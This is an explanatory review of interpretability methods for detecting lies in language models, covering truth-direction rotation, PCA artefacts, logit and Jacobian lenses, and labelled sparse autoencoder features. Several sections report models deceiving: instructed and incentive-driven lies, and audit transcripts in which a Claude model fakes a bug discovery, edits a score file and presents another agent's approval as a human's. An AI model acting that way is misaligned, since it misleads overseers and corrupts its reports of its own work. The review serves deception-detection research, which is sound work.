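The researchers measured how distinct the paths are by training a classifier to sort trials into the three types. Its inputs are the three projections at every layer, or 96 numbers for a 32-layer model. On new statements it was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they also held out a fifth of the system prompts, accuracy fell to 77%. They take this as evidence that the classifier isn't merely relying on semantic cues in the prompt. But all the lying prompts ask for false information, so a held-out lying prompt still shares that meaning with the ones used in training.

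A baseline of 33% also makes the task look harder than it is. Every honest trial follows the same control prompt, while successful and failed lies follow lying prompts. With equal numbers of each type, a classifier that always recognised the control prompt and guessed at random between successful and failed lies would score 67%. If the real classifier also identified every honest trial, its 90% score means it separated successful from failed lies with 85% accuracy. On held-out prompts, 77% would mean only about 66% accuracy at that task, where random guessing gets 50%.

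### Lies that nobody asked for

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on incentive-driven lies, which they call implicit. In one scenario, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman who must do whatever he can to make the sale. A customer asks whether the rigged emissions test was an accident, and the model says yes, but it says no when prompted to be honest. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios in the other dataset from the researchers' examples. In one example, a shopping assistant gets a reward for selling a device that doesn't work well.

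The factuality directions turned away from each other here too, and the average paths for honest and deceptive answers ran close to those from the explicit experiment. The classifier gives a more exact comparison:

| Trained on | Tested on explicit lying | Tested on implicit lying |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit lying | 90% | 68% |
| Implicit lying | 76% | 82% |

All four figures are far above 33%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the patterns generalise between the settings. The 68% is less impressive against the baseline of 67%, because the control prompts in the implicit setting also tell the model to be honest. The ability to recognise such prompts could account for most of the transfer from explicit to implicit lying. The 76% in the other direction is harder to explain that way. A breakdown of which types the classifier confused would show how much it learned about lying itself.

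### Rotation without deception

Yang and colleagues tested whether the rotation is specific to lying by using a perspective puzzle that involves no falsehood. Alice and Bob face each other across a table, with a plant on Alice's left. In the control condition, the model says where the plant is from Alice's point of view, which it can copy from the prompt. In the other condition, it answers for Bob, so "left" becomes "right". The direction that separates left from right started out the same in both conditions and then rotated almost as far as in the lying task.

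A rotating direction doesn't by itself indicate deception, since it also appears when the model correctly works out what Bob sees. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who reads such figures. The researchers suggest that rotation is a general way for a model to transform something it has already represented.

They also tested sycophancy by telling the model to agree with the user and adding a wrong opinion to each question. They used hallucination as a negative control. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared questions the model got right at least eight times with questions it got wrong at least eight times. They expected no rotation, because a model that lacks the answer has nothing to transform.

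To check each result against chance, they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recalculated the drop in cosine each time:

| Task | Average drop in cosine | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Perspective | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a drop at least as large as the real one. The results for lying and perspective are clear. For sycophancy, 63% of the shuffles gave a drop at least as large as the real labels did, although the paper counts sycophancy among the tasks that show rotation. Hallucination, the negative control, passed the test.

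Shuffled labels can produce large drops because the measure picks the most extreme of 256 pairs of layers. In the sycophancy task, the user's stated opinion is always wrong, so the prompt contains the word "False" when the statement is true and "True" when it is false. Part of the difference between the groups may come from those words.

The case for treating hallucination separately depends on other evidence. When the model was hallucinating, true and false statements were less cleanly separated, and in later layers they formed curves rather than two clusters on a line. Yang and colleagues point out that the cosine means little when one direction describes the groups so poorly. That is a fair reason to distrust the 0.88, but it also means the cosine can't rule out rotation.

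### Earlier accounts of the reversal

In 2023, Campbell and colleagues reported a similar reversal in the 80-layer Llama-2-70b-chat. They trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads to tell true from false statements under an honest prompt, then tested them under a lying prompt. Before about layer 23, many probes still worked, with accuracies of up to 90%, but after it many fell far below chance, some to 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy still separates true from false statements well, but with the labels swapped. The probes' weights showed the same change, from parallel to opposite.

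They suggested that the model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates the result at around layers 19 to 23. They also noted a similarity to earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, who gave models examples with wrong labels to imitate. Activity also diverged after a critical layer in that work, although nobody had told the model to lie.

In 2024, the forum post *iterative refinement stages of lying in llms* divided the process into three stages, using PCA plots of Llama-2-7b-chat:

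- At around layers 8 and 9, the activations under honest and lying prompts form separate clusters.
- At around layers 13 and 14, true and false statements separate under both prompts.
- From around layers 13 to 15, the two truth directions turn from parallel to perpendicular, and they are opposite by about layer 19.

The post concludes that the model "first figures out the correct answer even when prompted to lie". This conclusion requires the truth to be readable in the same form under both prompts before the reversal starts, but the second and third stages begin at almost the same layers. The gap may be just as narrow in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Long and colleagues' plots of that model, true and false statements separated gradually between layers 8 and 14, while the cosine reported by Yang and colleagues starts to fall at layer 9. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different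 prompts, but it suggests that the stages overlap.

The order of the stages also varies. In the post's figures, the activations separate by prompt before they separate by truth, whereas in Yang and colleagues' main figure they separate by truth first. PCA shows whatever varies most at each layer, so the order may depend on how different the two prompts are.

*Interpretability of LLM Deception*, a related paper presented at NeurIPS in 2024, extended the three stages to 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that progress through the third stage reliably predicts whether a model is capable of deception. In the forum post's example, Qwen-1.8b-chat never lied in response to the post's only lying prompt, and its two truth directions stayed almost parallel through the last layer. This could be less surprising than it sounds, because a model that ignores the instruction to lie gives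 the same answers under both prompts, so any layer that represents the answer will have parallel directions.

### Could the answer alone reverse the direction?

The same reasoning suggests a simpler explanation of the whole phenomenon, though this is an inference from the design of the experiments, and Yang and colleagues don't test it directly. The late layers may mostly represent the answer the model is about to give. To lie, a model has to answer "False" to a true statement and "True" to a false one. The step from false to true statements would therefore point towards "True" under an honest prompt and towards "False" under a lying one, whether or not the model has transformed its representation of the truth.

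At the last token before the answer, the direction from false to true statements must partly reverse when the model lies. In the final layer, the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False" when its activation has a positive projection onto a certain direction, u. If it answers honestly, true statements have positive projections and false ones negative, so d(honest)·u is above zero. If it lies every time, the signs swap and d(lying)·u is below zero. The two directions therefore have opposite signs along u, though they need not be opposite overall.

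A small model shows how this could look like rotation. Let t be a direction that represents the truth of the statement, and let w, at right angles to it, represent the answer. If T and W are the sizes of the two parts, then

d(honest) = T t + W w

d(lying) = T t − W w

cos θ = (T² − W²) / (T² + W²)

Now keep T fixed and let W grow as the model settles on an answer:

| Truth part T | Answer part W | Cosine |
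|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 |

The directions go from parallel to perpendicular and then towards opposite, although the truth part stays the same. An answer part about 1.6 times as large as the truth part would give a cosine of −0.45 in the late layers, which matches the average drop for lying. The arithmetic is the same as for negated statements, with the instruction to lie in place of the word "not". The forum post similarly says that "rotation" may not be the most accurate word and that the later layers may project the lying activations into a different subspace.

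The perspective task shows that the reversal isn't specific to deception, but it doesn't rule this explanation out, because it also swaps the answer, from "Left" to "Right". Sycophancy swaps "True" and "False", as lying does. Yang and colleagues also removed the trials in which the model didn't follow the instruction, so the answer in the remaining lying trials is always the opposite of the truth. Without that filter, the average drop for lying was 1.29.

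Failed lies, where the prompt asks for a lie but the model answers correctly, offer a better test of whether the answer alone caused the reversal. If it did, the cosine should hardly drop for these prompts. It dropped by 1.03, compared with 1.45 for successful lies, which is weak evidence that something besides the answer contributes to the reversal. The 1.03 average comes from only six prompts and could be mostly noise, since shuffled labels in the sycophancy data gave larger drops more often than not.

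Hallucination is also informative, because the model is consistently wrong without being instructed to be. If late layers represent the model's answer, the truth directions for known and unknown questions should be opposite in those layers. They need not be parallel in early layers, since the model may have no early representation of the truth for questions it gets wrong. The observed drop of 0.88 could reflect a fall in cosine from about 0 to about −0.9, or it could be noise. Reporting the average early and late cosines separately would show which.

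The narrowest version of the explanation, that the activations encode only the next word, seems less likely. When told to lie, Llama-2-7b-chat often wrote something like "\*wink wink\*" before its answer, yet its truth directions reversed at the last token of the prompt. The classifiers also carried over to some extent to the implicit scenarios, which called for "Yes" or "No". If the answer is responsible, the activations probably encode a planned verdict rather than a particular word.

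Researchers could separate the two possibilities by having the model answer with a letter, with A meaning "true" in half the trials and "false" in the other half. The letter would then cancel out of the averages, so any remaining reversal would have to come from the verdict or from the truth. To test whether that reversal is related to deception, they could use a harmless rule that swaps the answers. One of Campbell and colleagues' "lying" prompts already does this. It tells the model to output "True" if the statement is false and "False" if it is true, without mentioning lying.

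A reversal that came from the answer would still be useful for finding the layer at which the model commits to a false answer, but it wouldn't distinguish a lie from a word game. The studies also swapped activations between honest and lying runs to find the parts of the model responsible. From their version of this experiment, Yang and colleagues conclude only that the rotation and the lie seem to have a common cause.

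### How PCA makes curves out of random steps

Yang and colleagues drew their paths along directions fitted from labelled trials. Researchers can also apply PCA to the path itself and plot it along the two or three components with the most variance. This needs no labels, but PCA introduces some of the shape seen in the plot.

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a path across layers is a series of steps, each starting where the last one ended. If every step went in a random direction, the path would be a random walk:

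x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

Here ξ(t) is a random step with mean zero. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk. They wanted to understand plots of a network's parameters during training, but the result holds for other series of this kind.

1. In a space with far more dimensions than there are steps, random steps are almost at right angles to one another. If each has a length of 1, the dot product of x(s) and x(t) is therefore close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t.
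2. The shape that PCA draws depends only on these dot products, after centring. They are the same for every long random walk, so the picture is too.
3. The position along component k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first component is half a wave, the second a full wave, and the third a wave and a half.
4. The variance along component k is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, its share of the total is 6/(π²k²).

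The first component therefore holds 60.8% of the variance, the second 15.2% and the third 6.8%. (The paper's text rounds the total for the first two to about 80%, but its formula gives 76%.) For a single path, randomness alone would produce a high share of variance in two components, although such a share is often taken as a sign of a simple process behind the data.

For a random walk through 32 layers, the expected coordinates are as follows, scaled so that the first component starts at 1:

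| After layer | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| 16 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 24 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 32 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.33 |

Plotting the first component against the second gives a U, and plotting it against the third gives an S. These shapes are Lissajous curves, which come from combining two waves of different frequencies. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projected paths matched the predicted curves closely.

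A U-shaped path of activations across layers does not by itself show that the model lies in stages, because a random walk can produce the same shape. The activation reaches an extreme on the second axis at layer 16 and then comes back, which could be read as the model recalling the truth, deciding to lie and moving on to the lie. In a random walk, the turn comes halfway along whatever range of layers the researchers plot. If they leave out the first eight layers, the random walk's turn moves from layer 16 to layer 20, whereas a real change would stay at layer 16.

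The result is only a guide to real paths, because the model's layers don't add random vectors. The result also requires the steps to spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, but its updates may be concentrated in far fewer dimensions. If the steps share a common drift, the first component captures the drift and the waves begin with the second. The waves also appear when there is a constant pull back towards the starting point, though the variance then falls less steeply from one component to the next.

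### Phantom oscillations

The problem also affects data other than random walks. Shinn (2023) described "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA finds in data that contains none. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that these waves appear when signals change smoothly over time or space, or when copies of one signal are slightly shifted. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so paths across layers are smooth in this sense.

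*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has a simple example of the second cause. Every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal, z(t), but with a slightly different delay, τ. For small delays,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate at which the signal changes. PCA needs one component for z and another for z′, although there is only one signal. Something similar could happen with lies. Suppose 100 answers all go through the same change, some at layer 10 and others at layer 11 or 12. PCA could give one component for the change itself and a second that peaks while the change is under way. The second might look like a brief moment of decision, but it would only reflect the differences in timing.

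*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes how to recognise the artefact. Each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies hold more of the variance. Curves that follow this pattern need further explanation before anyone interprets them as stages, though they don't rule stages out.

Yang and colleagues calculate the rotation they report from cosines between two directions in the full 4,096 dimensions, without PCA, so it isn't a phantom oscillation. Drawing paths along directions chosen in advance also avoids the artefact, because a random walk along a fixed direction has no built-in turning point. Dyer and Kording mention another method, jPCA, which is designed to find rotating paths and can find them where none exist. It analyses how activity moves over time, not the angle between two directions.

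### Comparing paths with random walks

Fixed directions don't remove every effect of randomness. Suppose two paths coincide up to layer 9 and then take independent random steps of length 1. After m more layers, the typical distance between them in the full space is √(2m), which is 2 after two layers, 4 after eight and 6 after 18. Any two prompts that the model processes differently can therefore be expected to produce paths that start together and steadily diverge. To connect the divergence to lying, researchers need to compare it with the divergence between two honest prompts that differ by a similar amount.

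They can make a similar comparison for the shape of a path:

1. Calculate the update between each pair of neighbouring layers.
2. Replace every update with a random vector of the same length, and add the vectors up to get an artificial path.
3. Draw the artificial path with exactly the same method as the real one.
4. Repeat this many times, and check whether the real turning point, or the share of variance in two components, falls outside the range of the artificial ones.

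Two kinds of artificial path help test whether a turn in the real path marks a stage. The first keeps the length of each real update but randomises its direction, which preserves the growth of activations with depth but removes any common drift. The second shuffles the order of the real updates. The drift remains because the path still starts and ends at the same points, but the pattern of growth is lost. A turn that stands out against both kinds of path is a better candidate for a stage.

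Paths plotted in the same figure need the same axes. Hadid and colleagues warn that running PCA separately for each condition gives each its own coordinate system, so the shapes can't be compared directly. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, avoided this by stacking all their paths into one table and running PCA once. Their paths traced how small transformers changed during training, and two components accounted for 27.5% of the variance. That figure shouldn't be compared with the 76% expected for a single random walk, because a combined analysis needs a benchmark from its own set of artificial paths.

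Carroll and colleagues also plotted, as landmarks, two known ideal solutions to the task on the same axes, without using them to fit the PCA. For some models, the path bent towards one solution on its way to the other. Because they knew what each landmark represented, they could interpret the bend. A study of lying could use average activations from separate sets of honest answers, lies and harmless answer-swapping as landmarks, to see which landmark a new path approaches.

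Kitouni and colleagues checked their components more directly by keeping only the first few components of the activations, setting the rest to zero, and letting the network finish its calculation. The network lost little accuracy, so those components held most of what it needed for the task. The same check on a lying model would show whether the components in a path plot are enough for the model to keep giving false answers to questions it can answer correctly.

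## Charts of decoded words and labelled features

A path or a scatter plot can show that activity differs between honest and deceptive answers, but readers have to work out what the difference is about. Other charts attach words to the activity, such as "Sydney" in a cell of a grid or "deception and betrayal" next to a row of a heatmap. Some of these words are decoded, meaning that a fixed calculation converts the activity into words from the model's own vocabulary. Others are labels that a person or a second language model wrote after looking at examples. Decoded words and labels look alike on the page, but readers can misinterpret a decoded word, whereas a label can itself be wrong.

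### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens turns a middle-layer activation into the words the model would predict if it stopped there:

1. Take the activation of one token after one layer.
2. Rescale it in the way the model normally rescales its final activation.
3. Multiply it by the output matrix, which the model itself applies only after the last layer. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.
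4. Convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Print the most likely token in the cell for that position and layer, and colour the cell by its entropy.

Each score in the third step is the dot product of the activation and one word's direction. A deception score is calculated the same way, but the word directions come from the model's weights, so finding them doesn't require examples labelled as honest or deceptive.

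Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each cell's colour shows the entropy in bits, which is 0 when one token has all the probability, 2 when four tokens are equally likely, and 6 when 64 are. Every cell shows its most likely token, even if that token's probability is only 2%, so the colour matters as much as the word.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) points out that the logit lens assumes all layers use the same coordinates. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the output matrix reads "Canberra" along (1, 0) and "Sydney" along (0, 1). If a middle layer stores "Canberra" along (0, 1), its activation might be (0, 3). The logit lens would give "Canberra" a score of 0 and "Sydney" a score of 3, so it would print "Sydney", which would look like a lie even though the layer stored "Canberra".

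The tuned lens corrects this mismatch with a separate linear map for each layer. Researchers train each map on ordinary text so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. In the example, a map that swaps the two coordinates turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), which decodes to "Canberra".

Both lenses produce words from the model's vocabulary, but the tuned lens adds a trained map between the activation and the word. Because this map learns to predict the final output, it may print a word as soon as the activation contains enough information to guess it. For example, an activation that encoded only "Australia" and "lie" might decode to "Sydney" before any layer had computed which city to name.

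### Candidate lies before the answer

Huan and colleagues drew a logit-lens grid for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompt told the model to answer in one word and to lie or deceive the user, then asked for the capital of Australia. The grid includes the template markers between the question and the reply, where possible answers appear before the model has written anything:

| Token | Words decoded in later layers | Entropy | Prediction after the last layer |
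|---|---|---|---|
| The question mark | "Canberra" | about 2 | The marker that ends the user's turn |
| The marker that opens the next turn's header | "New York", "Sydney" or "Perth" | about 6 | "assistant" |
| The last marker before the reply | "Melbourne" | not reported | "Melbourne" |

Huan and colleagues call this rehearsal. The first row is evidence that the false answer wasn't a simple error, because the correct answer was available at the question mark even though the prompt had already asked for a lie.

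However, they also found rehearsal when the model was telling the truth. The decoded answer again appeared early, and the last layer replaced it with the next piece of the template. An early answer is therefore not a sign of lying. The two cases differed in the content at the template markers, where false answers first appeared under the lying prompt.

Chat models generally seem to start preparing their replies while still processing the user's message. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" could be decoded from the finished chat model while it was still processing the user's sentence. At the same position in the version before assistant training, only words such as "pain" and "now" could be decoded.

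The second row of the table, where the leading word is "Sydney", is weaker evidence than it looks. An even spread over 64 tokens would also have an entropy of 6, as would one over about 400 tokens if the calculation used natural logarithms. "Sydney" may therefore have had a small probability, and "Canberra" may not have been far behind. Printing the probability of the correct answer in every cell would show whether the false candidates had displaced it.

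The grid also covers only one question, although Huan and colleagues report similar observations for other prompts. A better summary would count how often a false answer outranks the correct one at the markers, under lying and honest prompts, across a few hundred questions.

### Words the model might say later

A model that conceals something may never write the relevant word, so a prediction of the next token can miss it. Anthropic's researchers developed the Jacobian lens to find the words that an activation makes more likely now or at any later point. For each layer l, they calculate

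J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the activation of token t after layer l, and h(final, t′) is the last-layer activation of the same token or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table showing how much each number in the final activation changes when one number in the earlier activation changes slightly. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts. They then decode an activation with

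softmax(U · norm(J(l) h))

where U is the output matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J(l) left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The tuned lens also puts a matrix in this place, but obtains it by training a predictor.

Averaging across contexts separates an activation's general effect on which words the model is likely to say from its effect in one context. For example, an activation that represents France may make "Paris" more likely in one prompt and "euro" more likely in another, while making "France" somewhat more likely in most prompts.

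The words still come from the model's vocabulary, but researchers can partly choose which ones readers see. In Anthropic's interactive viewer, they can pin words they want to track, such as "secret", and a heatmap then shows how highly each pinned word ranks at every token and layer.

### What the readouts contained during concealment

Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to transcripts from the alignment audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company carried out before releasing the model. In four cases, they found words related to deception or rule-breaking where the nearby text gave no obvious sign of either:

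| What the model did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in a codebase, then planned to insert one and present it as a discovery | "panic" at the comma where the plan changed, then "fake" on the verb "add" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system it measured | "manipulation" while typing the false values, "realistic" in the sentence about making the edit |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so | "hiding" as the tool call began, "secret" just after the wrong output |
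| Had a second agent approve its action, then presented the approval as a human's | "fake" and "fraud" while writing the message, "unsafe" while acting |

These are the closest examples in this field to everyday concealment, because nobody told the model to deceive and the behaviour occurred during long working sessions. In the first case, "fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written any word related to deception, so the readout wasn't just repeating the text.

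These examples are also individual transcripts, and some of the words have other possible sources. The system prompt in the third case described tool calls as private, and the researchers think "hiding" reflects that. "Panic" means only that the activation tends to make the model say "panic", which does not establish an emotional state. It would be useful to compare the edited score file with a session in which the user openly asks for realistic placeholder numbers. If "manipulation" disappeared and "realistic" remained, "manipulation" would be the better evidence of deception.

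A decoded word also doesn't show what it refers to. In the case of the invented bug, "fake" presumably refers to something the model was making up. But "fake" also appeared in a case discussed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report Anthropic publishes with a new model. An auditor had fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 received these results but ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability, so the transcript contained two fabrications that "fake" could describe. The researchers interpret "fake", along with "injection" and "fraud", as describing the search results.

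In a third case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through a staged blackmail scenario, and "fake" seems to have referred to the scenario itself. A monitor that only searched readouts for "fake" could not distinguish a model's own deception from its suspicion of someone else's or its awareness of a test. The paper lists this as a limitation, since the lens produces a collection of concepts without showing how they relate.

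The readouts may help with the dispute over role-play. When Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, "fictional" or "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, but neither word did when the model spoke as Claude. If this held for characters who say false things, a chart could separate in-character falsehoods from other falsehoods that look the same on a truth direction, though it wouldn't settle whether an in-character falsehood counts as a lie.

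In a more controlled experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout immediately after those words, much more strongly than when the inserted choice matched the model's preference or when the inserted text contained a factual error. The model still went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases. Arguing for an option it had rejected comes close to an insincere assertion, and the comparison rules out that "BUT" simply appears after any inserted text. The experiment doesn't show that the same signal accompanies insincere statements the model begins by itself.

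### Counting suspicious words

The researchers also tested models that colleagues had trained to misbehave, so they knew what to look for. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a credit-card number validator, and counted how often words like "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten near the start of its reply. These words were common in the trained model and almost absent from an unmodified one.

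The signal appeared even when the model didn't make a false statement or give a cheating answer, so it seems to reflect a general disposition. It was also present after the first stage of training, when the model had only learned from documents describing coding cheats and had not yet been rewarded for cheating. At that stage, the words might reflect knowledge of such cheats rather than an intention to use one.

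Counting related words can exaggerate the evidence. In a separate experiment, the model processed a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals. After the first few words, nearly all 80 ranked highly in the readout, including those the model hadn't reached yet. The researchers conclude that the model represents the category through the words that belong to it. "Fake", "fraud" and "trick" in one cell may likewise be one signal that the chart displays three times.

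Another model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the user asked for 17 times 23, and never appeared in the unmodified model. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions, which is good evidence that the choice of lens matters. But the two words appeared alongside others such as "ai", "chat" and "bot", so a reader who didn't already know the hidden objective could easily have overlooked them.

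The absence of suspicious words is harder to interpret than their presence. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, estimates that the activity behind the decoded words makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one test, researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The knowledge it used to continue must have been stored somewhere the lens didn't show. The researchers warn that the lens could miss a well-practised form of deception in the same way.

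The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't interpret some readouts from later layers. Most of the results come from Anthropic's models, whose activations outsiders can't record, though the company has released code that works on open models.

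### Sparse autoencoder features and their labels

The sparse autoencoder features that Long and colleagues used as axes are not tied to words. The autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's activity, which is zero or positive. A common training objective is to minimise

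‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f

where ĥ is the reconstruction on the right-hand side of the first formula. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

A feature chart usually has one row per feature and one column per token, with each cell coloured by f. Unlike the projection onto a deception direction, f has a natural zero, so a blank cell means the feature was inactive. The numbers come from the model's activations, but the autoencoder's training determines how they are divided among features.

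To label the rows, researchers collect the passages that activate each feature most and ask a person or a language model to describe what they have in common. The label is therefore a guess about what activates the feature. Researchers can also run the feature's direction through the logit lens and label the feature with the words it promotes. This second kind of label is read from the model and describes how the feature affects the model's output.

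*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes several ways labelled features can fail. Researchers often grade a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active, but a feature with an accurate label may still play no part in the network's calculation. An autoencoder may also split one of the network's features into several. Autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

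### Why top examples are persuasive

People find patterns in a direction's top examples even when the direction is random. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the last layer. They then picked individual coordinates, which they call neurons, and random directions in the same space. For each one, two annotators looked for something in common among the ten highest-scoring sentences. As a baseline, the annotators also examined sets of ten randomly chosen sentences, without knowing which sets were which.

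| What the annotators examined | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten sentences for a neuron (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten sentences for a random direction (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The low figure in the last row shows that the annotators weren't imagining patterns everywhere. The top sentences did resemble one another, but just as often for random directions as for the model's own neurons. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

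Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie near each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to come from the same neighbourhood.

The patterns also changed with the collection of text. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels included people taking a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's activation space, so the same direction leads to different sentences in each. On average, the team found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

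These percentages don't apply directly to sparse autoencoder features, which are trained to be active on only a small share of text, but a deception chart that uses these features carries a similar risk. A labeller might see a feature respond to betrayals in novels and call it "deception", even though it might not respond when a model lies to a customer. The best check is to test the label on the kind of text the chart will show, including texts where the labeller expects the feature to be inactive.

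### Do features labelled "deception" respond to lies?

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game adapted from Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win and gives it an invented record of five rounds. In the sixth round, the model is secretly the Fascist Leader and needs votes, and the other players demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying, but the newly elected president can forgive it. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

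The team examined the lies with Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched for features by keywords such as "deception" and "falsehood". Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions responded reliably. (The paper's appendix describes two of the inactive features as "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search.)

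A likely explanation is that these features respond to text about deception rather than to lying itself. "I am a Liberal" is a lie in this game, but it contains no words about lying, and a labeller who saw only discussions of betrayal wouldn't have known the difference. Probes that give high scores to honest confessions have the same problem. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have no feature for lying, or may have one with an unrelated label that the keyword search missed.

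The secrecy feature may not detect lies either, because the whole prompt is about hidden loyalties. There is no comparison with a model that plays a real Liberal and truthfully says "I am a Liberal". If the secrecy feature is equally active in that case, it reflects the game rather than the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted features labelled as deceptive in another model and report that the lies mostly continued.

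They had more success when they didn't choose features by label. They wrote 149 prompts that gave Llama models an opportunity for insider trading and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but didn't make it, and everything else, which they counted as refusals. From about 65,000 features, they selected those whose average activity differed most between trades and refusals. Heatmaps showed clear contrasts between these two groups, which also formed separate clusters in t-SNE plots.

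The abstract describes this as a separation of "deceptive versus compliant responses", but the categories are based on whether the model traded, not whether it lied. An openly illegal trade counts as deceptive, and a trade that the model fully disclosed could too. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the features with the largest differences were labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". An order to buy shares contains a quantity and a refusal usually doesn't, so the heatmap may mostly distinguish trade orders from other text.

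The researchers also chose the features because they differed between the two groups, so only new prompts would show whether the contrast persists. The two experiments used different scenarios and were designed to answer different questions too, so the results don't establish that unlabelled features detect deception where labelled ones fail. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The inactive deception features are still a useful warning against reading a blank row as a sign of honesty.

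### Descriptions in whole sentences

Several newer methods describe an activation in free text, which could show how concepts relate. Instead of "fake", the output might be "the search results are probably fabricated". *Verbalizable Representations* distinguishes three approaches:

- Researchers insert the activation into a new prompt that asks for a description, and the model itself completes the text.
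- They train a separate system on activations paired with questions and answers, then ask it about new activations.
- They train one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must carry.

In all three methods, a language model writes the words. The model has access to the activation, unlike a labeller who sees only example texts, but it can add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic's researchers warn of this risk and say the methods take much more compute to run than a lens.

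The risk is greater for deception because the surrounding story is easy to guess. If an activation contains traces of a secret role and a suspicious question, a fluent describer may write that the model intends to lie, whether or not it does. Accurate reconstruction in the third method doesn't rule this out, since a description could be wrong about the intention but right enough about the game to allow it. Comparing descriptions of honest and dishonest players with the same role and question would show whether the descriptions depend on the answer or only on the role and question.

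### Attribution graphs

The methods so far label activity at one point in the model. An attribution graph connects labelled features to show how they contributed to a particular output:

1. Describe the activity on one prompt with features from a sparse autoencoder or a similar method.
2. For each pair of features, estimate how much the earlier one contributes to the later one, by multiplying its activity by its approximate effect.
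3. Do the same for each feature's contribution to the output.
4. Keep the largest contributions and draw them as arrows.

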